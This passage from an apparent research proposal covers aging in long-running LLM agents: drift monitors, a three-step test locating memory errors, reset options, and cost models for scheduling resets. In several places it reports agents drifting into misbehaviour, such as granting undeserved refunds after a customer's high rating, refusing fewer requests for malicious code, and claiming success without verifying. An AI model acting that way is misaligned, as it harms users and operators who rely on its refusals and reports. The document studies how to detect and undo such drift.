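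VIGIL gave no false alarms, but seven episodes are too few to show how it would perform over months. Even if all 140 agent episodes were independent, a detector with a true rate of one false alarm per 50 agent episodes would have about a 6% chance of giving none. Repeating the test with three random seeds added little evidence, because the detection results were identical each time.

*Nautilus Compass* (2026) is a plug-in that monitors coding agents for forgotten user instructions, such as "always verify before claiming success". It uses text similarity to rate each turn as aligned, neutral or deviating. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.92, which means it ranks a random case of drift above a random normal case 92% of the time. A detector with this score could still raise many false alarms. For example, it might catch 84% of drifting turns and wrongly flag 16% of normal ones. If 5% of turns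 drifted, only about one alarm in five would be real.

The plug-in also adds its rating to the agent's prompt, which may change what the agent does next. Testers should therefore turn it on only if the deployed agent will use it too.

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that turns a coding agent's actions into a graph and checks it with fixed algorithms. The monitor does not use a language model as the judge because the judge's unpredictability would add to the agent's. It checks each step within a task, so an operator would have to compare its results across sessions to detect aging.

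After a real change, such as a new model, the old baseline may no longer apply. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a monitor's calibration may then have to be suspended and rebuilt. Until it is rebuilt, the operator cannot rely on the monitor's stated false-alarm rate.

Şenol recommends first showing that a detector works on records as long as those it will monitor. An operator could do this by planting a known fault in a copy of the agent, such as deleting a tenth of its notes, and counting the sessions until the detector raises an alarm.

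## Finding the degraded part and choosing what to reset

When a detector shows that an agent has become worse, the operator still doesn't know which part is at fault. It could be the agent's notes, the search that retrieves them, the files it works on or the server that runs the model. Resetting the wrong part throws away useful state and leaves the fault in place.

### A ladder of three tests

Zhu and colleagues locate memory errors by asking an agent the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent answers normally. In the second, a program replaces the agent's search and returns every stored entry that contains the right value or a competing one, whatever the agent searches for. In the third, the program bypasses the store and supplies the passages of the original conversations that state those values. Nothing marks the right value, so the model still has to pick it out.

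If A1, A2 and A3 are the accuracies under the three conditions, then

retrieval error = A2 − A1

writing error = A3 − A2

use error = 1 − A3

The table shows invented accuracies for one agent at two ages.

| Condition | Accuracy at session 8 | Accuracy at session 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as it is | 88% | 50% |
| Perfect retrieval | 91% | 70% |
| Original evidence supplied | 96% | 95% |

At session 50, the agent gets half the questions wrong. Retrieval errors account for 20 percentage points of that, writing errors for 25 and errors in using the evidence for 5. At session 8, the figures were 3, 5 and 4. Retrieval and writing have become much worse, while the model uses good evidence about as well as before. Without the session-8 column, an operator could mistake a fault the agent always had for degradation.

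The result depends on the order of the tests. If the memory system recorded a fact badly and would also have failed to find a good record of it, the ladder counts only a writing error. Fixing the writing alone could gain less than 25 points, or more than 25 if better notes are also easier to find. Zhu and colleagues describe the ladder as pointing to a likely stage for repair, not as an exact breakdown of causes.

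Some systems put their whole memory in the prompt, so they have no search to replace. For these, a program checks whether the right value appears in the memory text. If the value is missing, the error counts as a writing error. If the value is there but the agent missed it, the error counts as a retrieval error. Naive RAG can be used to check the method itself, because it stores every exchange word for word and a writing error above zero would suggest a mistake in the test.

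To run the ladder on a deployed agent, an operator needs the original logs and questions with known answers, such as questions about facts the user recently confirmed. The questions should take the form of ordinary tasks. When Zhu and colleagues replaced direct questions with tasks, systems that search a store lost more accuracy at retrieval. Systems that keep their memory in the prompt more often overlooked a value they still held.

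### One wrong answer and two repairs

The same mistake can need different repairs in different agents. In the example described earlier, a user's budget app works with ZephyrBank and Alex's works with StarlingBank. When Zhu and colleagues asked seven memory systems which bank the user's app works with, six answered StarlingBank.

Perfect retrieval corrected the answer for Naive RAG, LightMem and MemoryOS. Mem0, Summarize and Consolidating answered correctly only when given the original conversations. Mem0 had stored the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording that "it" meant Alex's app, and no entry linked ZephyrBank to the user's app, so no search could have fixed the answer. Rebuilding Naive RAG's store, by contrast, would only reproduce the same text, and probably the same answer.

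Adding the missing fact to a damaged memory may not be enough either. When given only the original evidence, gpt-6-luna answered at most 3% of questions wrongly at session 50. Zhu and colleagues then placed the same evidence among the text that each system had supplied. The error rate stayed at 2% for Naive RAG but rose to between 8% and 20% for the five systems that extract or rewrite their memory. At session 8 it had been 2% to 4% for all of them. The old text apparently distracts the model, which is a reason to replace a damaged memory instead of patching it.

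### Changes that are not about facts

The ladder works only for questions whose answers appear in the history. It cannot explain why an agent refuses fewer harmful requests or has started choosing careless tool settings. For those changes, this proposal extends the comparison of aged and fresh copies by swapping one part at a time between them.

Suppose a fresh coding agent with clean files completes 90% of a set of tasks. With the aged agent's memory and clean files, it completes 84%. With a fresh memory and the aged agent's files, it completes 70%, and with the aged agent's memory and files, it completes 62%. Clearing the memory would raise success from 62% to 70%, but repairing the files would raise it to 84%, so the operator should start with the files.

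If the memory is at fault, the tester can look for the responsible note by removing half the notes from a copy and repeating the probes. With 64 notes, six rounds can isolate one harmful note. The search can fail if several notes cause harm only in combination, as in Zhao and colleagues' household tests, where each lesson was harmless by itself. Starting with the notes the agent wrote around the time its scores began to fall is often quicker.

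### Aging in the software underneath

An agent also relies on ordinary programs, such as the server that runs its model, the database that holds its notes and any tools it has written for itself. These programs can undergo software aging in its original sense even when the notes are sound.

Researchers have found small memory leaks in current model servers. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) ran the same model on six server configurations for 36 hours each. Every configuration leaked memory, at rates from 1.8 to 157 kilobytes per hour. At the highest rate, a server would take about nine months to lose a gigabyte. Response times and throughput barely changed, so an agent whose answers have become worse over a few weeks probably has a different problem. However, they ran each configuration only once, and a slower or rarer fault might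 not appear in 36 hours.

One of the servers leaked 103 kilobytes per hour under a light load and 31 under a heavy one. Cotroneo and Cukic infer that the leak depends mainly on running time rather than the number of requests, so the server behind an agent may keep aging while nobody uses the agent.

Programs written by language models may need closer monitoring. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, had a model write four web applications and put each under load for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four. In an application for storing credit card passwords, it rose by about 1.5 gigabytes, a rate that would have used up the server's 16 gigabytes in under three weeks. The application's response time fell during the test, so its users would have had no warning.

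The measurements covered the whole machine, which weakens the evidence, because Machida and colleagues found that a machine's free memory shows a trend almost all the time. In an earlier study of model servers, *A Comprehensive Software Aging Analysis in LLMs-Based Systems*, Santos, Machida and Andrade ran three older models for 48 hours at three loads, and memory use rose in all nine tests. But in the tests of one model, OPT, the memory use of background programs such as the firmware updater and the app store grew by a larger percentage than that of the model's own process. An operator should therefore record memory use separately for each program.

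The simplest check is to restart the programs, leave the agent's notes, files and conversation in place, and repeat the probes. If the scores recover, the fault was probably in the running software. This check takes little effort, so it makes sense to do it before any reset that deletes something the agent has learned.

### What each reset clears

| Reset | What it clears | What stays | Main risk |
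|---|---|---|---|
| Restarting the programs | Leaked memory and stuck connections | Everything saved to disk | Interrupted work |
| Fresh context | The current conversation | Notes and files | Forgetting plans the agent never wrote down |
| Compaction | The full text of the conversation | A summary, notes and files | Lost or distorted details |
| Rebuilding memory from raw logs | Errors made in writing and rewriting notes | Logs and files | Learning the same bad lesson from the logs again |
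| Rollback to a saved state | All changes since the save | Errors already present in the save | Losing everything learned since |
| Full restart from the initial state | All accumulated state | The model, prompts and tools | Losing everything the user has explained |

Restarting an agent's programs does not necessarily reset the agent. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's servers, describes agents that shut down after about two minutes without activity and start again when something happens. They lose unsaved variables and open network requests but keep their saved state, database and schedules. An agent could therefore restart fifty times a day and still have the same wrong note about its user's diet.

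### Fresh contexts and compaction

After a shutdown or a long wait, the model needs a record of what the agent was doing, and Cloudflare describes three ways to provide it. The agent can reload the entire conversation, which is simple but makes the model process all of it. Before stopping, it can write a short note about what it is waiting for and what to do with the result. Or it can keep a structured plan and mark each step when it is done, which Cloudflare considers the most robust method for long-running agents.

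Starting a fresh context from a plan could remove the effect of a long conversation, but the plan has to be correct. In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, a fresh start helped only because the model received the right intermediate result. If a coding agent has marked a broken migration as complete, its next context will begin from that error. A harness can reduce this risk by running the relevant tests before it marks a step as done.

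For conversations that last months, Cloudflare suggests keeping only the latest messages, replacing older ones with a summary, or keeping decisions and approvals while dropping routine exchanges. It does not report tests of how well these methods work. Keeping only the latest messages would lose the skincare brand that a user mentioned once in session 4, and dropping routine exchanges might lose it too.

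Cloudflare also notes that the original messages can stay in a database after the agent summarizes them. The operator needs those messages to rebuild the memory if a summary is poor.

### Rebuilding and rolling back

The best evidence for rebuilding memory from raw records is Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiment, in which GPT-5.4's lessons did harm when the model updated them after each puzzle but not when it wrote them all at once. A rebuild therefore has to work from many original records together, because putting old sessions through the same summarizer one by one will probably lose the same information again.

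Rebuilding a personal planner's memory is cheap. With gpt-6-luna, Zhu and colleagues spent $1.10 to $18 per memory system on 18 timelines of 50 sessions each, or about 6 cents to $1 per timeline. These figures include answering the test questions but exclude calls whose results they had already saved and models they ran on their own computers, so a first run would cost somewhat more.

Rebuilding an agent's notes from its logs can bring the drift back if the logs contain its cause. For example, an agent that learned to grant undeserved refunds because a customer gave it a top rating may learn to do so again, unless the operator first removes or labels that episode. A rebuild also discards any correction that someone typed directly into the notes, unless the logs record it.

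A rollback avoids rewriting but requires a save from before the fault. *End-User Effects of Microreboots in Three-Tiered Internet Systems* explains that restarting a conventional program often works better than restoring a checkpoint, because the restart discards corrupted temporary data that the checkpoint may have preserved. For an agent, the control chart can help the operator choose a save. In the worked example, the cumulative sum was last zero at checkpoint 3, so a save from checkpoint 3 or earlier is a reasonable first candidate. The operator can load it into a copy of the agent and run the probes before restoring it in the live agent.

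Rolling an agent back to an earlier session does not undo what has happened since. An agent returned to session 15 will have no record that its user changed gyms in session 30, or that it has already sent an email canceling the old membership. Someone has to add such events back from the logs. Notes and files also have to be restored from the same moment, or the notes may describe a migration as not yet started when the files already contain half of it.

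### Restarting only the faulty part

Candea and colleagues tested restarting only part of an online auction site with 500 simulated users. They divided the application into components, such as one for placing bids and one for browsing categories, and deliberately caused faults. Restarting a single component usually took about half a second, compared with 19 seconds for the whole server process. On average, 78 requests failed per recovery with component restarts, compared with 3,917 with process restarts.

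The recovery program first restarted the suspected component, which was the least disruptive remedy. If that did not help, it restarted the web component, then the application, the server process and finally the operating system, and after that it called a person. Mistakes in the early steps did little harm. Fifty component restarts cause about 3,900 failed requests, roughly as many as one process restart, so 49 of the 50 could be unnecessary without leaving users worse off.

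The same approach worked for memory leaks. When free memory ran low, a program restarted components one at a time until enough was available. It recorded which ones released the most memory and restarted those first the next time. Over 30 minutes, 1,383 requests failed, compared with 11,915 when the whole process was restarted.

A proposed order for an agent is to restart the programs, start a fresh context, rebuild the search index, rebuild the notes, repair the files and, if nothing else works, return the agent to its initial state. The operator repeats the failed probes after each step and stops when the scores recover. The operator should save a copy of the agent before the first step, because a reset also destroys the evidence of what went wrong. A weak alarm can justify starting a fresh context, which loses little if the plan is up to date, but not deleting a year's notes.

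These restarts had limits that also apply to agents. Candea and colleagues made a component produce bad record numbers, and restarting it was enough if the numbers were empty or impossible. The restart also got the site working when the numbers were plausible but wrong, but a person still had to repair the database. An agent's notes are full of plausible values. For example, "StarlingBank" is a plausible name for a bank, so no restart will reveal that it belongs to Alex's app.

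*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) describes how to build programs that can safely stop at any moment. Such a program keeps all the data it must not lose in dedicated stores. The paper uses the term "soft state" for data that the system can reconstruct from other sources. An agent's designer could keep the original logs and the facts the user has confirmed in dedicated stores, and treat summaries, lessons and search indexes as soft state. The operator could then delete any summary without first checking whether it was the only record of something.

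Candea and Fox also recommend that stored data expire unless something renews it. In their example, an email provider keeps a user's profile for six months after each login. Expiry dates would suit many of a planner's notes. If the note "avoids dairy" had expired on the date of the June medical test, the planner could have asked about the result instead of leaving out cheese in July.

### Parts with different ages

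Only the parts that a reset clears return to age zero. Candea and colleagues note that, in conventional software too, the more data a program keeps elsewhere, the less of its data a restart can clean. An agent with a fresh context, old notes and older files is only partly renewed, so no single age describes it.

| Part | Last renewed | Age at session 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Just before session 100 | 0 sessions |
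| Notes | Rebuilt after session 60 | 40 sessions |
| Project files | Never | 100 sessions |
| Server process | Two days ago | 48 hours |

Suppose the context adds 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate for each session since its last reset, and the notes add 0.05 points for each session since their last rebuild. An operator clears the context every ten sessions but never rebuilds the notes. Just before the reset at session 100, the failure rate is 6%, with 1% from the context and 5% from the notes. The reset lowers it only to 5%, and ten sessions later it reaches 6.5%. A test that ended just after the first reset would have shown the rate falling from 1.5% to 0.5%, which would look like almost complete renewal.

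In ChainSWE, the coding benchmark described earlier, starting a new conversation barely changed the models' success, because the damage was in the code they had already written.

Rebuilding the notes removes the errors that accumulated through rewriting, but the history is still as long and contains just as many similar facts about other people. Naive RAG never rewrites anything, and it still became much less accurate with age. To reduce errors that come from searching a long history, an operator has to improve the search or move old material out of its reach, for example by archiving finished projects.

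The harness should therefore record when each part was last reset. Otherwise, a tester who counts sessions since "the last reset" will group together agents with very different memories.

### When maintenance does the damage

Routine maintenance can remove more from a memory than months of use. In Zhu and colleagues' replacement experiments, another model from the same family took over writing the memory at session 30, while the original model kept answering the questions. The table shows how many more facts were lost by session 50 than in a run that kept the original writer, as a share of the facts in memory at session 8. A negative number means that fewer facts were lost with the replacement.

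| Original writer → new writer | Self-managed notebook (points) | Summarize (points) | Consolidating (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini → gpt-6-luna | −21 | −3 | 7 |
| gpt-6-luna → gpt-4o-mini | 18 | 24 | −1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | 22 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | −5 | −4 |

The worst loss came when Claude Haiku 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model writing the Consolidating memory, which then lost a further 64 points. Haiku 5.5 also did poorly when it wrote to Consolidating on its own, losing 88% of the facts by session 50, while Haiku 4.5 lost 30%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a memory moves toward the level the new model reaches when it writes alone, whether or not that model is stronger overall.

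In the other memory systems, the change ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 3. Those systems keep old entries largely as they are, so a new writer can do little damage to them. The results for the rewriting systems varied widely between timelines. Summarize, for instance, lost an average of 24 points with a standard deviation of 50, so the average is a poor predictor of any one agent's result.

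An operator can upgrade the model that answers questions and keep the old one for writing notes until a test on a copy of the memory shows that the new model can write them safely. If the provider is about to withdraw the old model, the operator can save the memory, let the new model write to a copy for several sessions, and check how many old facts remain.

Ordinary cleanup carries a similar risk. The notebook that lost VelvetEssence had deleted 86 notes in one update and kept five. A harness could prevent this by holding any update that deletes more than, say, a tenth of the notes until a person or program has compared the old and new versions. Zhu and colleagues left tests of clearing and moving whole stores for future work, so AgingBench does not measure the damage those operations cause.

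### What an agent loses when its memory goes

Even a better model cannot recover some of what a memory contains, such as the fact that a user's library membership number is 46912. At session 50, gpt-6-luna still answered most questions about such facts when it used the notebook, so deleting the notebook would lose a lot of information. With the consolidating system it answered almost none, so clearing that system's memory would lose little apart from the recent facts, which it tracks well.

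The value of skills learned from experience is less clear. Krishnan compared two customer-support agents with the same model, prompt and tools, one with a persistent memory and one without. The agent with memory needed about a quarter as many tool calls per ticket, and its advantage grew during each session. But when judges compared pairs of replies, they preferred the agent without memory 74.5% to 80.7% of the time when they had a preference. Krishnan attributes this to tone. The agent without memory stayed apologetic and eager to please, while the other became more direct.

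Neither result shows which agent helped customers more. Fewer tool calls save money if the agent already has the answer, but they could also mean it has stopped checking. A reply can be friendlier without solving the problem. An operator would need to measure how many tickets each agent resolved before treating the change in tone as harmful drift or the drop in tool calls as a reason to keep the memory.

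Zhang and colleagues' 400-step experiment gives a rough estimate of how two kinds of reset would have affected four agents. Clearing the memory at step 400 would have returned each agent to its score without memory, while restoring its best saved memory would have returned it, at most, to its peak score.

| Model | Clearing the memory at step 400 (points) | Restoring the best earlier memory (points, at most) |
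|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +10 | +12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8 | +10 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0 | +22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +10 | +22 |

The researchers did not carry out these resets, and the peaks are partly luck, so the last column is optimistic. For GPT-5.5, a full reset would have been nearly as good as a rollback, without requiring saved copies. For Claude Sonnet 5, a full reset would have made a declining agent worse.

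The value of a reset depends on its effect on safety as well as on task success. Deleting SE-Agent's stored strategies should make it refuse most requests for malicious code again, but would also erase whatever it had learned about fixing bugs. The operator can measure both effects on a copy of the agent before deciding.

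## Scheduling resets

Resetting an agent too early discards useful memory and prevents few failures, while waiting too long lets failures happen. Maintenance engineers have long used a formula to balance these risks in machines, and software aging researchers adapted the method to restarts. It also works for agents, but some of its assumptions fit them poorly, and each mismatch changes the reset schedule.

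### Four states of an aging program

The model that Huang and colleagues published in 1995 has four states. A program starts out robust and does not fail. After a while it enters a failure-probable state, in which it still works but could fail at any moment. If it fails, someone has to repair it. If the operator restarts it first, it spends a short time rejuvenating instead. Both repair and restart make the program robust again.

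In the original model, the program leaves each state at a constant rate. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, let the time spent in each state follow any distribution. They assumed that a repair takes longer than a restart and costs more per hour, and they looked for how long to wait in the failure-probable state before restarting to minimize the average cost.

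They proved that the answer depends on how the hazard rate changes in that state. If it rises, there can be one best waiting time, but the operator should restart at once if the risk is already high enough when the program becomes failure-probable, and never if the risk stays too low to justify a restart. If the hazard rate is constant or falls, the best choice is always to restart at once or never. With a constant rate, the risk in the next hour is the same however long the operator has waited, so a restart that is worth doing later is worth doing at once.

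The best waiting time also depends on how long a repair takes compared with a restart. In one example with a rising hazard rate, Dohi and colleagues varied the repair time. The best waiting time was 356 units of time when a repair took twice as long as a restart, and 94 when it took 11 times as long.

The model assumes that the operator can see when the program becomes failure-probable. The operator of an agent can't see when its notes begin to mislead it, so a simpler calculation that counts time from the last reset is usually more practical.

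### The cost of a reset interval

Suppose the operator resets an agent at age T, or earlier if it fails. Let F(T) be the chance that it fails before age T, c_r the cost of a planned reset, and c_f the cost of a failure, including the reset that follows. The average cost per session is then

C(T) = [c_f F(T) + c_r (1 − F(T))] / ∫₀ᵀ (1 − F(t)) dt

The top of the fraction is the average cost of one cycle, from one reset to the next, and the bottom is the average number of sessions in a cycle. The best interval satisfies

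h(T) × ∫₀ᵀ (1 − F(t)) dt − F(T) = c_r / (c_f − c_r),

where h(T) is the hazard rate at age T. With a constant hazard rate, the left side is zero at every age and never reaches the positive number on the right, so the operator should never schedule a reset. With a falling rate, the left side is negative. Only a rising rate can produce a solution.

In this example, an agent's failures follow a Weibull distribution with shape k = 2 and a scale of 150 sessions, and a failure is ten times as harmful as a planned reset. A user might spend six minutes explaining a few things again after a reset, and an hour undoing a mistake after a failure.

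| Reset after | Chance of failing before the reset | Cost per session | Failures per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 0.4% | 0.104 | 0.4 |
| 21 sessions | 1.9% | 0.056 | 0.9 |
| 30 sessions | 3.9% | 0.046 | 1.3 |
| 50 sessions | 10.5% | 0.040 | 2.2 |
| 75 sessions | 22% | 0.043 | 3.2 |
| 100 sessions | 36% | 0.049 | 4.1 |
| Only after a failure | – | 0.075 | 7.5 |

The best interval between planned resets is about 50 sessions, with an average cost of 0.040 units per session, compared with 0.075 without planned resets. At that point, the agent has a 0.44% chance of failing in the next session. Since a failure costs nine units more than a planned reset, running the agent for one more session adds an expected cost of 0.040 units, the same as the average. After that, each further session adds more than the average.

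The cost changes little around the best interval. Resetting after 75 sessions instead of 50 costs only 7% more, so the operator does not need a precise estimate. But resetting every ten sessions costs more than not scheduling resets.

The cheapest schedule, a reset every 50 sessions, may still be too risky, because about one cycle in ten ends in a failure. To keep that chance at 2%, the operator has to reset the agent after about 21 sessions, which raises the cost per session by about 40%. That interval would be the cheapest if a failure cost roughly 50 times as much as a reset. For a failure such as sending private data to a stranger, setting a limit on the risk is easier than agreeing on a price. A 2% limit per cycle still allows nearly one failure per 1,000 sessions.

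When resets are much cheaper than failures, a shortcut gives nearly the same answer:

T ≈ s × [c_r / ((k − 1)(c_f − c_r))]^(1/k)

In the example, the interval is 150 × √(1/9) = 50 sessions. With k = 2, quadrupling the cost of a failure roughly halves the interval.

### Choosing an interval from limited data

Overestimating k can make scheduled resets worse than waiting for the agent to fail. Suppose the operator resets the agent every 50 sessions because k seems to be 2, with a scale of 150 sessions. If k is really 1 and the scale is the same, the resets raise the cost per session from 0.067 to 0.084. If k is 0.5, they raise it from 0.033 to 0.144.

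Dohi and colleagues estimate the cost directly from observed failure times, without assuming a particular curve, and choose the time at which it is lowest. In a simulation with k = 4, about 20 failures were enough to estimate the minimum cost, but the estimated interval kept fluctuating until there were about 50. A more gradual rise in the hazard rate would probably require more data.

The same idea works with the test of 100 copies described earlier, in which 15 copies failed for the first time in each range of ten sessions. If failures are evenly spread within each range and cost ten times as much as a reset, the costs per session are:

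| Reset after | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| 10 sessions | 0.254 |
| 20 sessions | 0.218 |
| 30 sessions | 0.217 |
| 40 sessions | 0.229 |

These figures are a reason to avoid resetting every ten sessions, but even with 60 failures they don't show whether resetting every 20 or every 30 sessions is better. The test stopped at 40 sessions, so the figures don't cover longer intervals.

The formula gives a long-run average, which suits a server that runs for years. *Age Replacement Under Alternative Cost Criteria* explains that researchers use such averages because finding the best schedule for a limited period is more complex. If an operator plans to retire an agent after 60 sessions, a reset at session 50 would cost one unit and protect only the last ten, so it is probably better to skip it.

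### Fixed, load-based and measurement-triggered schedules

The simplest schedule resets a system after a fixed time or number of tasks. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used a fixed-time schedule in *Is this machine playing?*, where agents explored a simulated island for 30 hours without an assigned task. After a few hours in one session, the agents became less active and often got stuck in idle loops, even though the harness compacted their context. Starting a new session every hour helped. The agents kept their memory files, which the harness prompted them to update five minutes before each reset. This experience supports resetting the context within a few hours, but it doesn't show that one hour is the best interval.

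The warning works like a checkpoint before a restart. *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation* (Garg, Huang and colleagues) models a long computation that the operator restarts right after saving its progress. The restart loses no completed work, because the program continues from the save. But restarting takes time, so with a constant hazard rate the restarts only delayed the program. The more steeply the hazard rate rose, the more time the restarts saved. An agent's operator can likewise reset the context just after the agent has finished a task and saved its notes.

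A load-based schedule delays a restart until load is low. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan describe a model of a server that loses all waiting requests when it restarts. One policy restarts the server at a fixed age, and the other waits for a set time and then restarts it as soon as the queue is empty. At its best setting, the second policy always lost fewer requests than the first. Similarly, an agent due for a reset at session 50 could finish a half-done booking first, as long as the harness sets a latest session for the reset.

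In the same model, the best reset interval depends on the goal. The interval that lost the fewest requests was much shorter than the one that maximized availability, because the aging server slowed down and its queue filled up before it failed. If an agent becomes slow or careless before it fails outright, a schedule based only on serious failures may also reset it too late.

Load can also replace time as the measure of age. Estimates of how soon a Unix workstation would run out of memory were shorter when they included its workload than when they used only elapsed time. They were also more accurate, because machines had failed well before the times the simpler method predicted. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* (Vaidyanathan and Trivedi, 2005) used such workload measurements to calculate restart schedules. If a planner's reset limit counted changed facts as well as sessions,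 the planner would reach it sooner in a month when its user moved house.

A measurement-triggered schedule resets a system when it shows signs of trouble. IBM sold a program of this kind for its servers. It recorded resources such as free memory, fitted several types of curve to the recent data and extended the best fit into the future. If a resource was on course to run out within a period set by the operator, the program requested a restart. It could also restart servers at fixed intervals and avoid hours when the operator did not want restarts.

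Trivedi and Vaidyanathan modeled a group of servers to compare restarts at fixed intervals with restarts triggered by predictions of failure. With one spare server, restarting at the best fixed interval reduced downtime by 26%, while prediction-triggered restarts reduced it by 62%. When the group could tolerate more than one failure at a time, fixed-interval restarts did better, reducing downtime by 95% to 98%, compared with 85% for prediction-triggered restarts. Trivedi and Vaidyanathan calculated these figures assuming that the predictions would catch 90% of failures.

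The second spare probably made the difference because restarts then caused almost no disruption. The best fixed interval fell from 100 hours to about one hour, and such frequent restarts also prevented failures that the predictions would have missed. This suggests resetting different parts of an agent on different schedules. The harness can start a fresh context at short, fixed intervals, because that disrupts little, but clear the notes only when there is evidence that they are doing harm.

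### Relearning after a reset

The cost formula assumes that a reset has a fixed cost and that the agent is most reliable right after it, but a reset that erases the agent's memory may leave it at its least reliable.

To measure the benefit of experience, Cloos and colleagues gave the same new tasks to agents with 30 hours of experience and agents with empty memory files. Within an hour, eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the 13 new agents. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. But the two groups did about equally well in a contest to build the tallest tower, so how much an agent loses in a full reset depends on the task.

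The table shows how early mistakes change the schedule in the 150-session example when each of the first ten sessions after every reset has an added risk of failure. As before, a failure also leads to a reset, so the agent has to go through those ten sessions again.

| Added risk in each of the first ten sessions | Best interval | Cost per session with scheduled resets | Cost per session without them |
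|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 sessions | 0.040 | 0.075 |
| 1 percentage point | 72 sessions | 0.058 | 0.083 |
| 5 percentage points | 143 sessions | 0.115 | 0.121 |

With the highest added risk, the agent should go almost three times as long between resets, and the resets save only about 6%. Dohi and colleagues' theorem does not cover a hazard rate that falls and then rises, but the operator can still calculate the cost of each possible interval and pick the one that costs least.

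If every session adds the same amount of information and every reset deletes all of it, the reset interval doesn't affect how much information is lost over time. Resetting after 100 sessions deletes twice as much as resetting after 50, but happens half as often, so the greater loss from resetting an older agent is not a reason to shorten the interval.

If the agent learns most of what it needs in its first few sessions, almost every reset erases the same amount of learning, so resetting often loses more. Suppose this adds two units of loss to every reset in the original example, including resets after failures. The total loss is then three units for a planned reset and twelve for a failure, and the best interval rises from 50 to about 89 sessions.

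An operator can use the same calculation to judge whether reducing the loss from each planned reset is worthwhile. If the harness keeps the facts the user has confirmed and restores them after each reset, a planned reset might count as a loss of a quarter of a unit instead of one. With a failure still counted as ten units, the best interval falls to about 24 sessions. The loss per session drops from 0.040 to 0.021 units, and the chance of failing before the next reset drops from about 10% to 2.5%.

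### When the operator corrects a mistake but keeps the memory

The formula also assumes that every failure leads to a reset. But a user whose planner books the wrong coworking space will often correct the booking without resetting the planner, so it keeps its notes and its age keeps increasing.

Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, covers this case for machines. A "minimal repair" gets a machine working again but leaves its failure rate where it was. If failures follow the same Weibull rate as before, the average cost per session is

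C(T) = [c_r + c_f (T/s)^k] / T,

where (T/s)^k is the expected number of failures by age T, and c_f now covers only the correction. With the costs from the original example, the best interval is 47 sessions, close to the earlier answer. But the cost of never resetting is now much higher. The agent would fail about 44 times in 1,000 sessions, compared with about two times with resets every 47 sessions, because no failure ever makes it young again. This formula uses the overall failure rate at each age, not the hazard of a first failure.

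Mistakes that are equally likely at any age do not affect this schedule. If the agent makes one such mistake per 100 sessions, the expected loss rises by 0.1 per session at every reset interval, so the best interval is still 47 sessions. A high failure rate therefore justifies frequent resets only if part of it grows with age.

### Resets that work only partly

A reset can leave old files or faulty notes in place, as in the earlier examples. Nakagawa describes three forms of imperfect maintenance, and each has a counterpart in agents.

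A reset has no effect when the operator restores a saved memory that already contains the fault. If one reset in five does nothing, the best interval in the last example falls from 47 to 39 sessions, and the cost per session rises from 0.042 to 0.052.

Maintenance may also remove a fixed proportion of a system's age. For example, a partial cleanup of an agent's notes might halve their effective age. The best interval for such a reset in this case is 27 sessions, and the agent's age eventually cycles between 27 and 55 sessions. The cost is 0.073 per session, about 70% more than with complete resets. A more thorough reset may therefore cost less overall than frequent partial ones.

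Maintenance may instead remove a fixed amount of age, as when an operator rolls an agent back by 20 sessions. If the operator does this every 50 sessions, the agent ages by 30 sessions each cycle. Such rollbacks can keep the agent reliable for long only if they happen at least every 20 sessions, but then the agent never keeps anything new. The operator will eventually need a more complete reset.

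Lam and colleagues propose a schedule for rebuilding memory from an unchanged log. If each memory update adds an error of at most ε, then 1,000 updates can add up to 1,000ε. If the system corrects its memory against the log every 50 updates, the error stays within 50ε plus whatever the correction misses. Their theorem assumes that the missed error does not grow over time, which could fail if the log contains a bad lesson or if old errors influence how the model reads it. The theorem also leaves out the resources each correction uses, so shortening the interval always improves the bound, and the theorem can't be used to find the best interval.

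The island agents show how errors can survive scheduled resets. One agent wrote in its notes that placing blocks on top of each other was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. This belief was false, but it persisted through the hourly resets because it was in the notes. After Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of it, the agent built taller towers. Another agent recorded that a rock could not be placed, but later tried again from a higher position and succeeded. Resetting the context more often would not have corrected either note.

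### Sudden changes between resets

Zhu and colleagues distinguish between gradual aging, which builds up as an agent's memory grows, and aging caused by events, such as a changed fact or a new model. Scheduled resets suit gradual aging, but a single event can make an agent unreliable the day after a reset, and it will stay unreliable until the next scheduled reset.

Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which apparently changed after one refund, resembles a program that has become failure-probable. Suppose a similar agent has a 1% chance of picking up a bad habit in each session. It never fails before it picks up the habit, but afterwards it has a 5% chance of failing in each session until someone resets it. As before, a failure counts as a loss of ten units and a reset as a loss of one.

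| When the operator resets the agent | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| Only after a failure | 0.083 |
| Every 40 sessions, the best fixed interval | 0.075 |
| When a detector notices the habit, with a 20% chance per session | 0.027 |
| As soon as the habit appears | 0.010 |

The fixed schedule saves only 10%, because most of its resets go to agents that have not changed, and agents that have changed wait many sessions on average for the next reset. Even a slow detector saves much more. These figures leave out the cost of running the detector, which could be considerable if it means giving the agent hundreds of probes after every session. False alarms matter less, since the cumulative-sum chart described earlier causes one unnecessary reset every 740 sessions, which adds only about 0.001 to the cost per session.

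An operator can combine the two approaches by resetting the agent after an alarm or at a maximum age, whichever comes first. The alarm handles sudden changes that the probes can detect, and the age limit handles gradual decline and some changes that the probes miss. The age limit can be longer if the detector is more reliable, but it should not exceed the oldest age tested.

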